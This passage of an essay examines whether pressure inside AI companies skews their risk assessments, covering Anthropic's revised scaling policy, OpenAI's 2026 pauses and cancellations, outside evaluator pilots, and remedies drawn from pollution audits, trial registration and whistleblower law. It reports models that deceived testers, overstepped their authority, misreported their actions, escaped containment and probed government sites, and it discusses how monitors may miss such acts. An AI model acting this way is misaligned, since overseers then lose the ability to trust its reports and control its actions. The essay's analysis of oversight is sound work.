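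Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, its own rules would have required it to slow down or stop alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done little good for the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to say that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

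Few people inside a frontier AI company have said as directly as Karnofsky that the consequences of a finding influence the people who make it. He was defending a change he had pushed for, and his case was stronger if the old rules looked bad. But the admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it more credible. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, because he was judging a process in which he took part, and the people who yielded in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had done so.

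The pressure he described can arise even if nobody knows what the chief executive wants, because everyone involved understands that a high risk rating could stop the company's work. If assessors lowered their ratings for this reason, that would fit collective sycophancy, but keeping the chief executive's hopes secret would not prevent it.

Anthropic's history suggests a way to test whether the consequences of a finding influence a company's risk assessment. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because its argument that the danger was small had become too weak. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had chosen caution when the evidence was unclear and the safeguards were manageable. Crossing the next thresholds would have required a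 pause. If the company demanded clearer evidence before declaring that a model had crossed one of those, the consequences were affecting its assessment. Outsiders would need the internal evidence and ratings for both sets of thresholds to check this.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from declaring it had reached a threshold. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because it requires Risk Reports, which state how dangerous the company thinks its models are overall, including some it uses only internally. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

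The new rules may make assessors franker because a bad finding is now less likely to block a release. For the same reason, the finding may do less to reduce risk. Suppose a tester privately puts a risk at 8 percent. Under the old policy, she would have written 4 percent to stay below a limit of 5, and the company would have released the model. Under the new one, she writes 8 percent and the company releases it anyway, with an explanation. The public is better informed, but no safer unless someone acts on the report. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances.

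Version 3.0 also raised the next threshold for automated AI research, from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic to one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. For a model that falls between the two thresholds, the company no longer has to produce the detailed safety argument it had promised under the old policy. A change like this can alter a decision even when every assessor's estimate stays the same, much as the reversed burden of proof did at Thiokol.

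Not every revision is a retreat. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Williams and Freund argue that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise that the company would break. That is a good argument for changing the policy, but it also means that many outsiders trusted the original promise too much.

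### Who the safety teams report to

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a restructuring that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

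The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story, and that the arrangement was not in dispute. The disagreement was largely about whether to call the arrangement a team. Separate leaders handled different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and all of them reported to Saachi Jain, Heidecke's interim replacement.

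Specialists who sit beside the people building a model should hear about problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But these specialists have managers with products to finish. And if the cybersecurity lead and the biology lead each hold part of a warning, they may fail to combine the parts, as happened to the groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

The reorganisations and departures are evidence of who could apply pressure, but they do not establish that a rating changed. If the new structure had made the safety staff compliant, OpenAI would probably have become less willing to hold models back. Over the following two months, however, it slowed one model, stopped training others and cancelled a release.

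### Costly decisions to hold back

OpenAI made four such decisions between July and September 2026:

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Paused much of its training for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach | The breach |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra | Internal tests of its hacking ability | The breach |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models | A model's escape from a restricted training environment | Its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites |
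| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The government website incidents and the pause |

OpenAI's August decision to slow the release of its Astra model was the closest to pure precaution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

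OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research systems brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covered, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company says it restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

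On 1 September, Reuters journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI had concluded Astra needed extra layers of protection. Two days later, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Without the original release date, nobody outside the company can tell whether the slowdown delayed Astra by a month or hardly at all.

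By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a launch planned for October. The model was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Jain said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done. In April 2025 OpenAI had used deception tests mostly to track progress, but seventeen months later poor results on such tests helped to stop a major release.

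This is good evidence that staff at OpenAI could deliver bad news and that leaders would act on it, at least in that month. Collective sycophancy would predict something different only if the leaders wanted to hear something else, and it is hard to say what they wanted by late September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down and Sam Altman agreed the same day. A tester with alarming results about GPT-6.1 was therefore reporting to a chief executive who had just publicly promised caution. But OpenAI also had an October launch to prepare for. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, too, so it still had a new flagship to sell after cancelling the model's successor.

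Public incidents preceded all four decisions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In its own incident report, OpenAI tied the pause to an escape on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since investigating the escape may have taken five days and the coming publicity may have made a pause easier to approve.

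Honest assessors would probably become more cautious after the Hugging Face breach, because it was real evidence about how OpenAI's agents behave as well as bad publicity. But a company eager to satisfy lawmakers and future shareholders would probably do the same. A costly delay over a danger that no outsider knew about, with no recent public accident, would better distinguish between the two explanations. The August slowdown comes closest, because OpenAI based it on its own tests of a model that had played no part in the breach.

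Companies also face pressure against slowing down. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI paused its training anyway, six days after news of the lawsuit. It deserves some credit for that, even though its executives had reportedly put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings earlier in the year.

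Anthropic also responded to incidents rather than forecasts. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its models had reached outside systems during tests.

### In-house and outside findings

If company assessors lean towards reassuring conclusions, outsiders who examine the same model or incident should tend to reach harsher ones. Only a few cases allow this comparison.

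The clearest disagreement concerns the US Department of Education. OpenAI said that its agents had found developer keys for government data but had gathered only public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this as of Condon's report in late September, though it may have been waiting until it was sure. The department found no evidence of any impact, which is consistent with both accounts because a failed attempt may leave no damage. Transluce's account is harsher, but Transluce had to infer whose agents they were, and an evaluator gains attention by finding something that a company missed.

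Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models while testing their hacking skills. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's own review of more than 141,000 test runs found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

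The figures of 19 and four are counts of different things. The institute counted individual actions, and a single incident can contain several. Anthropic counted incidents in which a model got out to real systems, about one for every 47,000 runs in its first review. Without knowing how many runs the institute carried out, or how it divided them between the models, nobody can convert its 19 into a comparable rate or conclude that Mythos 5 behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

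Anthropic's review was harsher than any outsider's in one respect, because it identified intrusions that two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A company that wanted only to look safe could have kept the intrusions from the public, though it would have risked a worse scandal if someone had found out later.

METR and OpenAI both examined the Hugging Face breach, but METR did so at OpenAI's request and with OpenAI's staff as its contacts. Their agreement about what happened would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two investigations with separate access to the evidence. OpenAI later dismissed two people who had worked on that investigation, for reasons still in dispute.

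Some findings come only from the companies themselves. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra may behave better, or the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's acts but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would still set off half as many warnings. An outside team could check this by running the same tasks with its own monitor.

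The comparisons are too few and too uneven to show a general bias. Transluce's claim suggests that companies lean towards reassurance, Anthropic's disclosures suggest the opposite, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of a bad test result. Outsiders also tend to learn of a company's mistakes more easily than of warnings it took seriously and dealt with privately.

### AI systems that help to judge risk

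AI models now help spot danger in other models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a system in which simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. The system pages human staff for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

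A sycophantic investigator could weaken such a system. Yao and colleagues found models that had gone through later training often dropped a correct answer when a user just asked whether they were sure. Suppose an assistant correctly identifies ten worrying results and a reviewer questions five of them. If the assistant backs down on three, the report lists seven, and the reviewer may believe the other three were false alarms. She might also become overconfident, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did after discussing their quarrels with a flattering model.

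This risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a study of whether safety staff change their ratings after talking to an AI assistant. A monitor that only reads logs has less opportunity to please people. A careful assistant could also counteract human deference, because it has no career to protect and can show everyone an awkward result at once.

One of OpenAI's rules should reduce the danger. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Unlike at Thiokol and NASA, the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue, so an ambiguous alert leads to a pause unless someone persuades the investigator or a colleague to withdraw it. According to 北京商报, in the September escape the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers were responding about three minutes later.

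### The private estimates behind the decisions

For all these decisions, the public knows what the company did and the reason it gave, but not what each assessor thought beforehand. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the GPT-4o update, what score it would have needed to fail, and which internal reports had mentioned sycophancy. Similar questions apply to the later cases. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the bar, but OpenAI has not published what the bar was or whether anyone moved it after the summer's incidents. Karnofsky described pressure on Anthropic's assessors but did not release a draft that would show whether a rating changed before publication.

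The record also leaves out most ordinary releases. Journalists write about a model when a company announces that it has cancelled it, but usually have nothing to report when a company overrules a worried tester and nothing goes wrong. If a company overruled its testers on nine launches and listened to them on one, the public might hear only about the time it listened.

A company's testers could be understating risk even when the company decides to withhold a model. Suppose a company won't release any model whose risk its testers put above 5 percent. The testers privately think one model's risk is 20 percent but report 10 percent, so the company cancels the launch and looks candid. They privately put the next model's risk at 8 percent but report 4 percent, and the company releases it. Outsiders would see no difference between this company and one whose testers believed the 10 and 4 percent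 they reported.

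## Interventions that protect independent judgement

An experiment could distinguish those two companies by changing whom the testers depend on, keeping the models and test results the same, and checking whether the reported risks rose. No AI company appears to have tried this, but economists have run a similar experiment on auditors who measure factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

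Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

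- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, nearly twice the usual price.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

The engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 percent over the limit. Some auditors had probably taken no readings at all, since the usual price of an audit didn't cover the cost of collecting and analysing samples.

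Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the change.

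This experiment comes about as close as any field study to the working test for collective sycophancy. Random assignment made the two groups of plants comparable, and the auditors' reports changed with their incentives. But auditors who invent a reading know it is false, so although the experiment shows that dependence can corrupt a report, it doesn't show that dependence can change what an honest assessor believes.

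The experiment also does not show that independence alone would have been enough, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. The repeat visits made cheating risky. If an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89 percent chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them. Reported pollution also rose sharply when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

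Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors already needed a certificate, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These rules, which resemble some proposals for AI auditing, had not prevented widespread false reporting.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punishes them hardest. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had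 ignored them.

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. A similar reform for AI would need someone with the authority to take the choice of assessor away from the company. It would also need measurements that a second team could repeat. A second team can repeat a test of whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, but the chance of a catastrophe can't be checked this way.

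### Naming the test before seeing the result

Researchers can mislead readers with accurate numbers by measuring many outcomes and presenting whichever turned out well as the purpose of the trial. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 22 percent. Trial registration addresses this by having researchers publicly name their main outcome before they have results.

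*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

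In 12 of the later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If researchers had been free to present those outcomes as their main results, about half of the later trials might have looked like successes, close to the share among the earlier trials.

Several other things could have caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin checked some of them. The later trials did not test treatments against stronger alternatives, since 64 percent used a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the earlier ones. Companies hadn't withdrawn their support either, and contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to rule out, since they leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside scientists had initiated most of the earlier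 ones.

Easier outcomes in the earlier trials probably don't explain the whole decline. About half of those trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which drugs can change more readily than they can prevent deaths. But trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events also succeeded less often, falling from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list. They do not claim that registration caused the decline, because too much else changed around 2000.

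Very large trials often show no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28 percent) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, benefit was unusually rare in the later heart trials but also unusually common in the earlier ones.

The effect looks smaller when registered and unregistered trials from the same years are compared, which avoids some of these problems. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials registered before they began with the rest of a sample of 322. If a trial registered in advance found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, a similar trial without advance registration would on average report a cut of about 35 percent, though the margin of error just includes no difference between the two groups.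 In acupuncture research, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found that significant results were about as common in registered trials (53 percent) as in unregistered ones (56 percent).

These results may be weak partly because many researchers register late. Of the 225 registered trials that Dechartres and colleagues found, only 74 were registered at the start, and 54 were registered after the data for their main outcome had been collected. A researcher who registers that late may already know which outcome to choose.

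Before testing begins, an AI company could register a risk assessment by giving an outside body its list of tests, the hours it will spend on each and the score that would count as crossing a threshold. This would limit how much assessors can slant their findings, including when they do so without noticing by deciding after the fact which of two mixed results matters more. A company could still register easy tests. Testers would also need freedom to follow up surprises, which they could report separately as unplanned findings.

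### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer. One possible remedy for silence is therefore to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic would have the same effect as someone who really disagreed.

Spirituality & Health (2018) published Nemeth's account of one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people agreed with her on a low sum. A third person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that B was sincere or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters scripted all the arguments and gave B the same ones in both cases.

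Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter gave more thought to the other side. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, then counted and graded the solutions participants came up with. Participants still did better with a sincere dissenter than with any version of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position.

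Other psychologists compared real dissent with appointed dissent among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. But none of these experiments measured whether people judged a danger correctly. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed, with some evidence that they can improve a group's performance.

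An official critic seems better than none, unless colleagues treat the criticism as a formality and come away more confident. A company could instead appoint people to its review panel who have already said they are worried. That would only work if the company had not driven such people away and they could disagree repeatedly without damaging their careers.

Collecting estimates before anyone speaks can reveal disagreement even when nobody is willing to dissent openly. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with ordinary group discussion. Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two. This evidence is limited because there were few studies and they tested the whole procedure rather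 than the effect of privacy alone.

On a safety panel, private estimates would help prevent cascades and silence. They would also help prevent shading if the chief executive couldn't see who wrote each estimate. Facts that only one member knows could still go unmentioned, so members would have to submit evidence along with their estimates. Collins describes another remedy for this problem, which is to tell the group each member's area of expertise. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that this brought out more of the information that only one member had.

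### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, saying that the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Evaluators whose pay and promotion do not depend on OpenAI have less reason to bias their estimates, and they can pass on worries that employees keep to themselves. OpenAI says it uses outside evaluators partly to protect against "self-confirmation".

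The first agreements, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and testing. They can also ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

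The other three pilots differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

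A comparison with the Gujarat experiment shows how much control OpenAI has kept:

| | Gujarat's new system | OpenAI's pilots, on the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Random | OpenAI chose the four organisations, and must approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Repeat checks | Engineers repeated 20 percent of readings | None announced |
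| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None announced |

The company therefore still has a way to select accommodating assessors, and Transluce hopes for a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access.

The terms on publication matter as much as access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most important ones because the public can't test them. But Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may not demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. These rules make some kinds of interference visible, just as registering a study makes it possible to see when an outcome is missing.

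Employees may still find it hard to speak to the assessors privately. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who feared her manager's reaction would be unlikely to contact the team under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

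OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, which the law did not require OpenAI to make. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet Altman's commitment, which the November announcement did not mention.

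Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Details of a model's design are valuable to rivals, and a description of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. The added risk from assessors may be small. If 2,000 employees already know a secret, telling six assessors increases the number of people who could leak it by 0.3 percent. But assessors may work with several competing companies. METR, for example, published a report in November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which makes sense because people often move between developers and assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had helped found Apollo Research, according to Korbak and colleagues.

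*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay protects everyone when the problem is a security hole. But if assessors find that the company's own risk estimate was too low, there may be nothing to repair, and a delay could let a launch go ahead before the public hears about the finding. One solution would be to set separate deadlines for the two kinds of finding.

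Arguments about auditors' access had begun before the pilots. US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter of 9 September whether it had restricted information for an independent audit by two research groups, METR and Redwood. The letter does not establish that OpenAI did so.

By early December, none of the four organisations appeared to have published findings from its pilot. When they do, the results could provide a comparison that research on collective sycophancy lacks, because OpenAI's staff and Transluce's will have judged much of the same material while depending on different employers. For a fair comparison, OpenAI's staff would have to record their own ratings before seeing Transluce's. If Transluce's ratings were consistently harsher, possible explanations would include shading by OpenAI's staff, differences in expertise, and an evaluator's interest in finding faults.

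### Legal protection for employees who speak up

Whistleblower laws address silence caused by fear of punishment. As the "Right to Warn" signers complained, most American whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the escape and told a government agency.

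California has gone furthest so far in protecting employees who warn about AI risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers warnings about a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Many serious concerns fall below that threshold. An employee who thinks a chatbot is harming vulnerable users one at a time might never find a single incident on that scale. When the evidence is ambiguous, she also has to judge how bad the outcome could be before she knows whether the law protects her for reporting it.

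The law also leaves out many of the people who might notice a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed its protections to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found a serious problem might not be protected, even though the engineers who build a system often see its faults first.

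Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for whistleblower protection nationwide. It would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief, so they would not lose protection just for being mistaken. The bill would protect reports made inside and outside the company, and bar contracts that force disputes into arbitration.

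In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August.

The word "specific" could cause trouble for someone who, like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, has a well-founded worry but can't quantify it. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But judges are used to dangers with a known history, and might find it harder to apply the standard to an unreleased model.

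Even a well-drafted law against retaliation does little for employees who keep quiet for reasons other than fear of punishment. An employee who has come to share her managers' optimism, for example, sees no problem to report. Retaliation is also difficult to prove, because a company can usually give another reason for a dismissal, and that reason may be true.

European rules do more for outside assessors. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. This makes it harder for a company to shut out every critic. But signing the code is voluntary, and free access does not give evaluators the random assignment or central funding that Gujarat's auditors had. The EU's AI Act also extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the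 Act. The Act requires makers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could argue that a careless assessment is a breach. An assessment that is careful but, in her view, too optimistic probably isn't one.

Drawing assessors at random from an approved pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would stop companies from picking lenient ones. But the pool would have to be large enough, and few organisations have the skills and security to examine an unreleased frontier model. The law does even less about selection among a company's own staff. It can protect a worried tester who stays, but once she resigns, the average no longer includes her estimate. A company could ask every departing assessor for a final written estimate of the risks and send it to the board, which would cost almost nothing. The board could then see whether the people leaving were more worried than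 those who remained.
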